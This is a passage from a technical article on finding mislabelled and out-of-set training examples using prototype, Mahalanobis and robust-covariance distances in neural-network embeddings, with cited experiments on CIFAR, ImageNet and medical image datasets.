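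Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance per direction and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the original estimate, and with $\alpha = 1$ the score ranks examples within a class by Euclidean distance. Values in between keep directions with very small estimated variance from getting enormous weights. Another option is to shrink each class's covariance towards the shared one, as a compromise between separate covariances and a single one.

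The remaining option is to reduce the number of dimensions before computing distances, usually by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. This also reduces the accumulated noise. In 20 dimensions, a good example's squared distance has a standard deviation of about 6, so the extra 25 from a five-standard-deviation shift stands out. But this only works if the shift lies in one of the 20 directions kept.

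### Which directions contain the evidence?

The directions worth keeping depend on the kind of bad example. Kamoi and Kobayashi split the 512 directions of a CIFAR-10 network's embeddings into the 9 with the most variance and the remaining 503. A classifier using only the 9 was 94.1% accurate, as good as one using all 512, while one using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. But the 503 low-variance directions were better for detecting images of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training set. Their AUROC was 0.941, compared with 0.881 for the top 9 and 0.939 for all 512. A version that ignored the labels and measured distance from the mean of all the data also scored 0.939, so the covariance made these images detectable with little help from the class labels.

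Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied a harder case in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Their network had learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and the outside images came from CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs of different things. The useful differences were in the roughly 120 directions with the most variance. Inside and outside images had similar distances in the remaining directions, so including them obscured the useful differences. The full Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.750, and keeping only the top 76 directions raised it to 0.797. The version that ignored the labels had an AUROC of 0.529, which is little better than guessing.

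Mislabelled examples resemble the second case more than the first. A dog labelled "cat" is a normal photograph from the dataset, and the information that separates dogs from cats reveals the error. An own-class distance that heavily weights hundreds of low-variance directions is therefore likely to be better at finding a stray X-ray than a wrong label.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed a way to remove the shared noise without choosing a number of directions. They fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, and subtract its squared distance from the usual one:

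$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) - (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all the embeddings. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) explains why this works by splitting the overall covariance into the spread within classes and the spread between class means. With $C$ classes, the between-class part occupies at most $C-1$ dimensions. In all other directions the two distances in the formula are almost the same, so they cancel.

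Ren and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. Two classes had means of −1 and +1 in the first dimension and 0 in all the others, with a standard deviation of 0.25 throughout. They drew 10,000 training points from each class and placed the outliers at −3 and +3 in the first dimension. Each outlier was eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, but the ordinary distance had an AUROC of only 0.831. The calculation for 768 dimensions gives a very similar value when applied here, since the shift adds 64 to a total whose standard deviation is about 45. The relative distance separated the outliers from the other points perfectly.

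The simulation favours the relative distance because the outliers differ along the same direction that separates the classes. If they had been shifted by eight standard deviations in the second dimension instead, both distances would have grown by about 64 and the relative distance would have missed them. The relative distance is therefore suited to finding wrong labels and outsiders that resemble the known classes, but it can miss an example that is odd in a way unrelated to any class difference.

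On real data, how much the relative distance improved on the ordinary one depended on the network. For networks trained from scratch, it raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810 for detecting CIFAR-10 images as outsiders to CIFAR-100, and from 0.531 to 0.690 for detecting DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria. For a pretrained language model sorting users' requests by intent, it raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning (further training on the task), the two distances scored almost the same on those requests, 0.979 for the ordinary and 0.976 for the relative. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative variation, leaving little to subtract. On the DNA task, however, the relative distance still scored higher after fine-tuning, at 0.720 compared with 0.559.

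### Vector length distorts the score

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested both of the method's assumptions and found that many networks violate them. In a high-dimensional Gaussian class, all embeddings should have nearly the same length. But in SwinV2-B, a strong image classifier, the lengths of real embeddings varied far more, both within and between classes, than those of artificial embeddings drawn from the fitted Gaussians. The spread of individual classes also differed considerably from the shared covariance.

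As a result, the score partly measured embedding length. Longer embeddings had higher distances, whether or not the image belonged to the dataset. Many images from outside the dataset had short embeddings and so passed as normal. Even plain black or single-colour images often passed, since they activate the network weakly. The short embedding at (0.5, 0.05) in the cat example passes for a similar reason.

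The fix proposed in Mahalanobis++ is to rescale every embedding to length one before computing the means and the covariance. It was tested on 44 ImageNet models and five sets of outside images, with each model's cut-off set to accept 95% of ordinary images. The average share of outside images wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B, it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%.

Rescaling helped 41 of the 44 models. One extreme case, a drop in error rate from 95.5% to 44.5%, accounts for about one point of the 7.6-point average gain. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation, whose lengths were already close to what a Gaussian predicts. For the larger of these, rescaling raised the error rate from 21.0% to 23.9%. The distribution of lengths is therefore worth checking before deciding whether to rescale.

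Length also affects which good images a detector flags. At the same cut-off, the ordinary images that the original score wrongly rejected for SwinV2-B came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 728 after rescaling. If the errors were random, they would come from roughly 900 classes. Cleaning training data with a detector whose errors are concentrated in certain classes will remove good examples disproportionately from those classes. A separate cut-off for each class would reduce the imbalance, but it would also flag examples in classes that have no bad ones.

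### When does covariance help?

The size of the benefit from rescaling depends on which models one tests. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared the same versions on 12 ImageNet models and the same five sets of outside images. These are the average error rates, again with 95% of ordinary images accepted:

| Score | 44 models | 12 models |
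|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 37.2% |
| Mahalanobis, length one | 34.9% | 36.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, length one | 38.9% | 36.1% |

The first column of results comes from Müller and Hein. On the 12 models, rescaling gained only about one point, and the relative distance gained nothing on average. Janiak and colleagues also tried partial rescaling, dividing each embedding by its length raised to a power $\beta$. A power of 0 leaves the embedding unchanged, and a power of 1 gives it length one. The best power varied widely between models and outside datasets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Choosing the power for each model from the ordinary data alone brought the average error rate down to 35.3%, a small improvement for the extra work.

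They also found that detection tended to be better when the embedded data varied in few directions around each point, and when the variance within classes fell off gradually from the widest direction to the narrowest. Both properties can be measured without known outliers, but these are correlations across models and may not hold for a new one.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on smaller datasets. The rescaled Mahalanobis score beat the original in 93% of tests with a convolutional network and 61% with a vision transformer, but it was rarely among the best scores overall. On ImageNet, however, the rescaled score was the best more often than any other, in 34% of tests, compared with 6% for the original. Keeping only the main directions of variance also improved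 the original score in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, but not by enough to put it in the leading group.

Even within one application, results can differ sharply by type of fault, so a test on one type is little guide to performance on another. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested the shared-covariance score on disturbed recordings of brain activity. The score beat comparable methods when the recordings had a changed sampling rate, shuffled channels or a different reference electrode. It was consistently worse than guessing when they had been through a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves, because the filtered recordings looked more normal than the clean ones.

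The distance to the nearest class also leaves out some information. *MahaVar* finds that ordinary images lie close to one class mean and far from all the others, and that this pattern helps to identify outsiders. This is another reason to record each training example's distance to every prototype, not only to the prototype of its labelled class.

There is also good evidence that plain prototypes are sometimes enough. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model's internal vectors can be used to tell if an answer is correct. They took the vectors for correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, reduced them to between 2 and 8 dimensions chosen using the labels, and computed one centroid per group. Across nine models, the AUROCs of centroid distance, Mahalanobis distance and several more flexible classifiers were all within 0.02 of a trained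 linear classifier's. Cho and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ mainly in their means rather than their spread, so modelling the covariance gains nothing. Using two or three centroids per group made results slightly worse.

Adding dimensions hurt performance more than using a simple distance did. For GPT-2, a linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.758 in 3 dimensions to 0.621 in 32. This task is closer to finding wrong labels than to finding strange images, because the goal is to decide which of two known groups an example belongs to. But Cho and colleagues chose their few dimensions using reliable labels. Someone cleaning a dataset has to choose them using the same labels that are in doubt, so the choice may preserve the labelling mistakes.

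A sensible way to look for wrong labels is to start with a plain prototype margin in a modest number of dimensions, then test whether a shared, slightly shrunken covariance does better. The case for using covariance is stronger for out-of-set examples, particularly ones that look nothing like the rest of the data.

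## What happens when bad examples help to set the prototype?

In the example of the four images labelled "cat", both prototypes came from other images and stayed fixed. In practice, the prototype is an average that includes the bad examples. They pull the prototype towards themselves and widen the estimated spread of the class. This makes them look less unusual than they are, an effect statisticians call masking.

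### How far the mean moves

Suppose a share $e$ of the images labelled "cat" are really dogs, and the dogs lie at an offset $D$ from the centre of the true cats. The prototype becomes

$$\mu = (1-e)\,\mu_{\text{cat}} + e\,(\mu_{\text{cat}} + D) = \mu_{\text{cat}} + eD$$

The centre of the true cats is now $e\lVert D\rVert$ from the prototype, and the centre of the dogs is $(1-e)\lVert D\rVert$ from it. At 20% contamination, the dogs' centre is still four times as far away as the true cats' centre. The two distances are equal at 50%, and above that the true cats look like the outliers.

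Individual images scatter around these centres, so detection gets worse well before contamination reaches one half. If both groups have the same spread, the dogs' average squared distance from the prototype exceeds the cats' by $(1-e)^2\lVert D\rVert^2 - e^2\lVert D\rVert^2 = (1-2e)\lVert D\rVert^2$. At 20% contamination, this gap is 40% smaller than it would be with an uncontaminated prototype.

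The four images show the effect. Here are their Euclidean distances to the cat prototype when a growing share of the "cat" images are dogs centred at (0, 4):

| Point | No dogs | 10% dogs | 20% dogs | 40% dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary cat | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.70 |
| B, mislabelled dog | 4.95 | 4.39 | 3.82 | 2.69 |
| C, cat with a long vector | 4.03 | 4.40 | 4.81 | 5.71 |
| D, neither cat nor dog | 3.50 | 3.68 | 3.93 | 4.60 |

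B starts as the most suspicious image. With 10% dogs it ties with C, and with 20% it drops to third, behind a good image of a cat.

### How the covariance hides a group

Mahalanobis distance suffers twice, because the dogs also stretch the covariance. If each group has variance $\sigma^2$ along the direction of $D$, the variance of the mixture in that direction is $\sigma^2 + e(1-e)\lVert D\rVert^2$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the dogs' centre is then

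$$\frac{(1-e)^2\lVert D\rVert^2}{\sigma^2 + e(1-e)\lVert D\rVert^2} < \frac{1-e}{e}$$

Moving the dogs further away increases both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the squared distance never passes the limit on the right. That limit is 19 at 5% contamination, 9 at 10%, 4 at 20% and 1.5 at 40%. At 20%, the centre of the bad group never measures more than two standard deviations from the prototype, however far away it really lies. A group five standard deviations from the true cats has a squared distance of 25 under the clean covariance and only 3.2 under the contaminated one.

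In 768 dimensions, a difference of at most 4 is so small compared with the ordinary variation among good examples that distance from the prototype barely separates bad examples from good ones. Even if the bad group is infinitely far away, the AUROC at 20% contamination is only about 0.53.

*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) gives a real example with 59 Italian wines, each described by 13 chemical measurements. Seven wines stand out clearly when the mean and covariance are estimated robustly, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance flags none of them.

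Sharing one covariance between classes reduces the problem, because it averages the extra variance from the misplaced group over all the classes. If only one of ten equally large classes contains such a group, the extra variance along $D$ is a tenth as large, and the limit when the group makes up 20% of its class rises from 4 to 40. Sharing helps less if several classes have errors along the same direction, as when cats and dogs swap labels.

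### Why the margin survives a lot of noise

The prototype margin compares two prototypes, so what matters is whether the difference between them still points the right way. Take $K$ equally large classes, and suppose each label is wrong with probability $r$ and lands on any other class with equal chance. The images labelled $c$ then contain a share $1-r$ from class $c$ and a share $r/(K-1)$ from each other class. Their mean is

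$$\tilde\mu_c = (1-r)\,\mu_c + \frac{r}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq c}\mu_j = s\,\mu_c + (1-s)\,\bar\mu, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{rK}{K-1}$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of all the true class means. Every prototype slides towards the same central point by the same proportion, so the difference between any two is

$$\tilde\mu_a - \tilde\mu_b = s\,(\mu_a - \mu_b)$$

With ten classes and 60% wrong labels, $s$ is one third. The prototypes are closer together than with clean labels, but the line between any two of them has the same direction. They coincide only at 90% noise, where the labels contain no information. If the true class means are also equally far from $\bar\mu$, every squared margin is exactly $s$ times its clean value, so the signs and the ranking stay the same.

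Own-class distance also benefits when the mislabelled images are spread evenly across the other classes. True cats then make up 40% of the images labelled "cat", while each other class contributes about 7%. If the class means are arranged symmetrically, the true cats' centre stays closer to the cat prototype than any other class's centre until the noise reaches 90%. The reversal at one half applies when the bad examples come from one place.

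Swapped labels are more dangerous. If a share $r$ of cats and dogs exchange labels, the difference between the two prototypes is multiplied by $1-2r$, which is 0.2 when 40% are swapped and zero at 50%. In the example, B's margin is still −1.1 with 40% of the labels swapped, while the margins of A, C and D are all positive. The straight-line distance to the cat prototype had ranked B below both C and D.

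In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove the same factor of $1-2r$ for classifiers that compare an example with two class centroids. They tested such a classifier on an artificial dataset that other researchers had designed to defeat common linear classifiers. With 40% of labels flipped, it made no errors in 125 trials, while a standard linear classifier trained with hinge loss had an average error rate of 42%. On the iris flower data, the error rates were 13% and 35%. But on one dataset with clean labels, the centroid classifier had an error rate of 19%, compared with 5% for the linear classifier trained with hinge loss.

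Two conditions limit the result, and one is class balance. Suppose a dataset has 900 common and 100 rare examples, and 5% of each have the other's label. The rare label then has 95 correct examples and 45 wrong ones, so 32% of its examples are mislabelled, although only 5% of all labels are wrong. Mislabelling multiplies the difference between two prototypes by $1 - e_a - e_b$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the shares of each label's examples that come from the other class. Here the factor is 0.67.

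The other condition is enough data, because label noise brings the prototypes closer together without reducing their random error. Suppose two classes lie five standard deviations apart in 768 dimensions, with 500 examples each. At 60% symmetric noise over ten classes, the separation between their prototypes falls to 1.67 standard deviations. The random error in that difference has a length of at least 1.75, so the margin becomes noticeably less accurate, even though it is right on average.

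### Leaving each example out of its own mean

An obvious first remedy is to compute each example's prototype from the other examples in the class, but it achieves less than one might expect. If $\mu_{-i}$ is the mean of the other $n-1$ examples, then

$$z_i - \mu = \frac{n-1}{n}\,(z_i - \mu_{-i})$$

Leaving each example out of the class mean when measuring its own distance multiplies every Euclidean distance in the class by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. The same is true for Mahalanobis distance with the class's own covariance, provided the class has enough examples to invert the matrix. The method also can't remove the influence of a group of mislabelled dogs, because leaving one out keeps all the others in the mean.

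Each example contributes to the prototype of the label it was given but not to the others, which biases the margin in favour of that label. With 500 examples per class and unit variance in 768 dimensions, this adds about 3 to the squared margin. The bias is minor when mislabelled examples average −25. With 60% symmetric noise over ten classes, however, they average only −8.3, and the bias cancels more than a third of that.

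### Medians

A few extreme values have little effect on a median. If 20% of a class lies far off in one coordinate, the median of that coordinate moves by only 0.32 standard deviations, however far away the bad values are. The mean moves by a fifth of the offset, so its shift has no limit.

Embeddings weaken this protection. If a group of bad examples is five standard deviations away and the offset is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, the group differs by only 0.18 standard deviations in each. For such small offsets the median moves almost exactly as far as the mean, so taking the median of each coordinate barely helps. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples, has a similar problem, because in many dimensions the good and bad examples are almost equally far from any central point.

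Experiments on real embeddings were also discouraging. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) mixed dog photographs into a set of cat photographs, using 2,048-dimensional embeddings from a pretrained network, and tried to estimate the mean of the cat embeddings. Even with many more images than dimensions, only two of the robust estimators were significantly better than the ordinary mean. With 10% dogs, both came close to the mean of the cats alone. One of them, median-of-means, splits the data into batches, averages each batch and takes a median of the averages. It had no clear advantage on word embeddings.

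### Repeated trimming and random subsets

Trimming means computing the prototype, discarding the most distant examples and computing it again from the rest. Repeating this can correct a bad first prototype, since each cleaner mean makes the remaining bad examples easier to detect. In the two-dimensional example with 20% dogs, the first prototype is (3.2, 0.8), which is 1.1 from the centre of the cats and 4.5 from the centre of the dogs. If the groups are tight, discarding the most distant quarter removes all the dogs and returns the prototype to (4, 0). PRISM's filtered class means work in a similar way.

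But the first round needs to be better than guessing. With a five-standard-deviation offset in 768 dimensions and 20% contamination, Euclidean distance has an AUROC of about 0.61, so trimming removes many good examples along with the bad ones, and progress is slow. This is another reason to reduce the number of dimensions first.

Drawing random subsets can avoid starting from a prototype that outliers have distorted. In *Image Outlier Detection Without Training using RANSAC*, Tsai and Peng (2023) found that most existing outlier detectors worked about equally well when fitted to clean images, and noticeably worse when the images included outliers. Their method repeatedly draws a small random sample, records each image's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the sample, and keeps the lowest value over all the draws. An outlier therefore gets a low value if at least one sample contains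 no outliers. Using this method to remove suspicious images before fitting the other detectors improved all of them.

If a share $e$ of the images are bad, the probability that a sample of $m$ images is clean is about $(1-e)^m$. With 20% bad images and samples of ten, this is 11%, so 41 draws give a 99% chance of at least one clean sample. A sample of only bad images would ruin the scores, but the chance of drawing one is about one in ten million per draw. If most of the images are bad, such a sample is more likely than a clean one, and the method fails.

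### The minimum covariance determinant

The minimum covariance determinant, or MCD, corrects the mean and the covariance together. It looks for the $h$ examples, usually between half and three quarters of the class, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the squared volume of the cloud of points, so this is the tightest subset of that size. Checking every subset would take far too long, and Hubert and colleagues describe a fast approximation:

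1. Draw a very small random subset, with one more example than there are dimensions, and compute its mean and covariance.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of every example in the class and keep the $h$ closest.
3. Compute a new mean and covariance from those $h$ examples, then repeat step 2. The determinant never increases from one round to the next.
4. Start again from many other random subsets and keep the result with the smallest determinant.
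5. Bring back all the examples within a cut-off distance of this result and compute the final estimates from them.

The last step, step 5, recovers some of the information lost in trimming. For well-behaved data in two dimensions with half the examples kept, the raw MCD estimates variances only 6% as efficiently as the ordinary covariance does. Step 5 raises this to 45.5%.

Robust statisticians compare such methods by their breakdown value, the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far off. The ordinary mean has a breakdown value of essentially zero, because one extreme enough example can do this. The MCD's can reach almost 50%. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) notes that no estimator can exceed 50% if its results stay consistent when the data is rotated or rescaled. When most of the examples are bad, they form the larger cluster, and an estimator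 cannot identify the smaller one as the real class.

A high breakdown value rules out unlimited error, but mislabelled dogs lie at a moderate distance and can still shift the estimate. The figure of 50% also requires far more examples than dimensions. With 1,000 images in a class and 768 dimensions, the breakdown value is only 11.6%. Hubert and colleagues recommend at least five examples per dimension, which here means 3,840 images per class. The random starts in step 1 also become useless, because with 20% bad examples the chance that 769 random images are all good is about one in $10^{74}$. A regularised version mixes the subset's covariance with a simpler matrix, as shrinkage does. Hubert and colleagues report that it worked well in simulations with up to 1,000 dimensions.

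### Using the MCD on a network's embeddings

In *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019) take a network trained on noisy labels and leave it unchanged. They run the MCD on each class's embeddings, usually keeping slightly more than half of the class, and average the resulting covariances into a shared one. They then assign each test image to the class whose Gaussian fits it best. The full version combines several layers of the network and tunes their weights on 500 images, chosen from a further 1,000 noisily labelled ones as the closest to their class.

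Their comparisons show how much each step contributed. These are test accuracies on CIFAR-10 for one network, a ResNet, with symmetric noise:

| Classifier | 40% wrong labels | 60% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own | 62.0% | 40.0% |
| Gaussian, ordinary estimates | 65.9% | 42.8% |
| Gaussian, MCD | 68.0% | 44.9% |
| Several layers, ordinary estimates | 68.6% | 46.5% |
| Several layers, MCD | 75.3% | 54.6% |

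On a single layer, the robust estimates improved accuracy by only about two points more than ordinary class means did. This fits the derivation above, in which symmetric noise does not change the directions between prototypes. The MCD helped more when combined with several layers. It also helped more on a second network, a DenseNet, where it raised single-layer accuracy at 60% noise from 60.1% to 67.7%.

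When 40% of the labels moved to one particular other class, the full method raised the DenseNet's accuracy from 56.3% to 86.4%, but the ResNet's only from 58.1% to 61.6%. All these figures measure accuracy on new images, which is indirect evidence about whether the method finds the bad training examples.

Lee and colleagues also prove that the MCD recovers the true mean and covariance as the data grow, if the bad examples are a minority and more widely scattered than the good ones. Wider scatter is a reasonable assumption for errors from many classes, but a less safe one for a batch of near-identical product photographs that all have the same wrong label. If the bad examples lie five standard deviations away in 768 dimensions but have 10% less variance in every direction, their formula for the covariance of a mixed subset gives a subset with 10% bad examples a determinant about 700 times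 smaller than a clean subset's. The MCD therefore selects the contaminated subset. This happens because the lower variance shrinks the determinant in every dimension, which outweighs the increase from the offset in a single direction.

### FINE: alignment with a main direction

In 2021, Kim, Ko and colleagues, in *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels*, replaced the class mean with a class direction. For each label they add up the matrices $z_i z_i^\top$ and take the eigenvector $u$ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction that accounts for most of the embeddings' squared length. An example's score is

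$$f_i = (u \cdot z_i)^2$$

Low scores are suspicious. FINE sets the cut-off by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores of each class and keeping the examples that probably belong to the curve with the higher mean, so it doesn't need to know the noise rate. It repeats the selection at every pass through the training data, computing the new directions from the examples it kept last time, so it is also a form of repeated trimming.

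In the cat example, with $u$ along the first coordinate, A scores 13.0, B 0.4, C 64 and D 4.8. B and D score lowest, so they are correctly ranked as the two most suspicious. The score depends on vector length, so the very short embedding at (0.5, 0.05) scores 0.25, lower than B.

Contamination can turn the main direction $u$ less than it turns the mean. With 20% dogs, the cat mean moves from (4, 0) to (3.2, 0.8), a turn of 14 degrees. The main direction doesn't turn at all if the average cat and dog vectors are at right angles, because the dogs only add a second, weaker direction. The advantage is much smaller for similar classes. If the average vectors are 45 degrees apart and equally long, the mean turns by 8.5 degrees and the main direction by 7. A large offset common to all embeddings also reduces the advantage.

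Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in $u$. The bound grows with the ratio of bad to good examples and shrinks as the two directions approach a right angle, but it is loose. In the 45-degree case, for example, the bound is 1.81 even with unlimited data, although the error can't exceed 1 and is actually about 0.12.

In their experiments, FINE had better precision and recall than selecting examples by MCD distance, under both symmetric and asymmetric noise. When the model was trained on the examples FINE kept, its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 69.4% with 80% symmetric noise, and from 85.0% to 89.5% with 40% asymmetric noise. On Clothing1M, whose errors arose naturally, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.9%. DivideMix, which separates clean from noisy examples by their training loss, reached 74.3% on Clothing1M, and 74.4% when FINE replaced its loss-based selection.

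### ALED: a robust test between two classes

*Adaptive Label Error Detection*, or ALED, combines several of these remedies. It works on two classes at a time, using a network already trained on the doubtful labels:

1. Take the embedding of every training image from just before the final classifying layer, and compute the two class means from the given labels.
2. Project the embeddings onto the line between the two means and onto a few random directions. The default keeps two components.
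3. Fit a Gaussian to each class in this small space with the MCD.
4. Compute how likely each image's position is under the Gaussian of its own label and under that of the other label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random directions, ten times in all, and average the likelihoods.
6. Flag the image if the other label's average likelihood is more than twice that of its own.

Label noise shortens the line between the class means but, with two classes and random errors, doesn't change its direction, so step 2 can safely use the doubtful labels. The MCD then works in a couple of dimensions, where data are plentiful and random starting subsets without bad examples are easy to find. The extra directions are chosen at random because the directions of greatest variance may reflect the bad labels.

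The main test used four medical image datasets with 5% of the labels changed at random. Its rival was confident learning, which works from the network's predicted probabilities. These are the average results over three trials with a pretrained DenseNet:

| Dataset | ALED recall | ALED precision | Confident learning recall | Confident learning precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 84.7% | 84.1% | 42.3% | 94.2% |
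| BloodMNIST | 90.7% | 96.3% | 28.9% | 100.0% |
| RetinaMNIST | 46.9% | 32.2% | 14.2% | 25.5% |
| BreastMNIST | 7.4% | 28.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ALED found far more of the wrong labels on the first two datasets, but with some loss of precision. Much of the difference comes from the cut-off, because confident learning often ranked the images about as well but flagged very few of them. With networks trained from scratch, ALED's advantage shrank or disappeared. On PneumoniaMNIST, its recall was then 89.6%, but its precision fell to 56.8%. Confident learning had a recall of 67.1% and a precision of 95.8%.

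About 27 of BreastMNIST's only 546 training images had wrong labels, and ALED found two of them on average. The MCD is unlikely to have caused the misses, since 546 images are plenty for two dimensions. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* suggests that the network had too little data to learn useful embeddings, and no choice of prototype or covariance can make up for that.

The robust Gaussians may also matter less than the projection. On PneumoniaMNIST with a ResNet, recall stayed between 86.4% and 87.7% whether ALED used 1 projection or 50. Only 5% of the labels were wrong. If the classes are balanced, that shrinks the distance between the class means by about a tenth, so there was little masking to correct. ALED still kept its lead over confident learning in tests with up to 20% wrong labels.

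A separate experiment tested whether cleaning improves the model, using a pretrained ResNet and PneumoniaMNIST with 10% wrong labels. Over 50 trials, removing ALED's flagged images from the training and validation sets and then retraining cut the error rate on clean test images by 33.8%. Standard confident learning cut it by 6.2%, and a version that uses embeddings cut it by 13.5%. ALED's gain is large, but PneumoniaMNIST is one of the two datasets on which it detects errors well.

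All the wrong labels in these tests were random, whereas human annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous images, and those mistakes are harder to detect. The datasets were small or moderate in size, and each had two classes or a two-class version. A dataset with more classes needs a separate run for each class against all the others, which a single Gaussian describes poorly. Like other margin-style scores, ALED can miss out-of-set examples.

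## Which embedding should be used, and from what point in training?

Robust prototypes help find a picture of a dog mislabelled "cat" only if its embedding still resembles those of other dogs. Once a network has memorised the wrong label, meaning that it has learned to classify the picture as a cat, the embedding usually lies among the cats, and no choice of mean or covariance will make it stand out. Whether the network has memorised the wrong labels often matters more than the choice of distance.

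### How a wrong label moves an embedding

Most classifiers turn an embedding $z$ into class probabilities $p_c$ using one weight vector $w_c$ per class. Training tries to raise the probability of the given label $y$. The direction in which $z$ would have to move to do this fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = w_y - \sum_c p_c\, w_c = \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,(w_y - w_c)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. If the network is almost certain that a picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, nearly all the probability is on "dog", and the push is $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}$. In a well-trained classifier the weight vectors point roughly towards the class prototypes, so the push runs from the dogs to the cats. It fades only when the network predicts "cat".

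Image B, the mislabelled dog, starts at (0.6, 3.6) and moves parallel to the line from the dog prototype to the cat prototype, ending at (3.6, 0.6). Its distance to the cat prototype falls from 4.95 to 0.72, and its margin rises from −4.2 to 4.2. The ordinary cat A has a distance of 0.57 and a margin of 4.5, so the two are now hard to tell apart. This is a simplification, because training adjusts weights that all images share rather than moving embeddings one at a time.

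Sharing weights also delays memorisation. With 40% symmetric noise over ten classes, 60% of dog pictures have the label "dog" and only about 4% have each of the other labels. Anything dogs have in common therefore becomes evidence for "dog", and the network has to use details specific to individual pictures to fit the wrong labels. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) traces this account to two papers from 2017, which showed that networks can fit pure noise perfectly but learn real patterns first. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) uses the early stage by adding a term to the training loss that steers the network towards its own early predictions, which are right for some of the mislabelled examples. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives the same two stages mathematically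 for a two-layer network.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when some small networks memorised wrong labels. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the networks predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples at 20% noise, and for 83% at 80% noise. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs, the networks predicted the assigned wrong label for 96–98% of the mislabelled examples.

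### Two epochs against forty

Li and colleagues tested most directly how this affects prototype scores in a November 2026 study. They took two image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a vision transformer and a convolutional network, and trained each on 11 sets of noisy labels, for a total of 22 settings. The labels included human errors, web errors and symmetric noise. Training lasted 40 epochs in most settings, well past the point where test accuracy peaked, and they saved copies of each network during training. They repeated every setting five times and scored 5,000 training images in each run.

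One of their scores is a prototype margin based on cosine similarity, with each example left out of its own class mean. These are the percentages of images with a negative margin in the vision transformer:

| Labels | Truly wrong | Negative margin after 2 epochs | Negative margin after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, best human labels | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.4 |
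| CIFAR-10N, worst human labels | 39.4 | 39.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 58.4 | 59.7 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100N, human labels | 41.3 | 42.7 | 1.1 |

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N are the CIFAR photographs with labels from human annotators. After two epochs, the count was nearly right on every noisy set. The count could be right even with many mistakes, but the ranking was also good. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the training loss had an AUROC of 0.980 after two epochs, and the margin was generally better than the loss while networks had fitted few wrong labels.

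After 40 epochs the network predicted the wrong label it had been given for 99–100% of the mislabelled examples, and most of the negative margins had disappeared. Someone who computed the margin only at that point would conclude that about 97% of the worst CIFAR-10N labels were correct.

The ranking by margin deteriorated less than the number of errors with negative margins. On those labels, only 7% of the errors had negative margins in the fitted vision transformer, but the margin's AUROC was still 0.843. Nearly all the margins were now positive, but mislabelled images still tended to have smaller margins than correctly labelled ones. Checking images in order from the smallest margin can therefore still find errors when a cut-off at zero finds few.

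These are the average AUROCs for fully trained networks, with results from nine text settings alongside:

| Score | 22 image settings | 9 text settings |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype margin | 0.888 | 0.578 |
| Training loss | 0.838 | 0.564 |
| Vote of the ten nearest neighbours | 0.733 | 0.534 |
| Label-swap score, from gradients | 0.949 | 0.723 |
| TracIn, which also needs earlier checkpoints | 0.935 | 0.760 |

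The margin was the best of the older scores that use only the final network. On images, it was better at finding random label errors than errors made by human annotators. With the vision transformer, its AUROC was 0.966 for 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.895 for human labels with a similar error rate.

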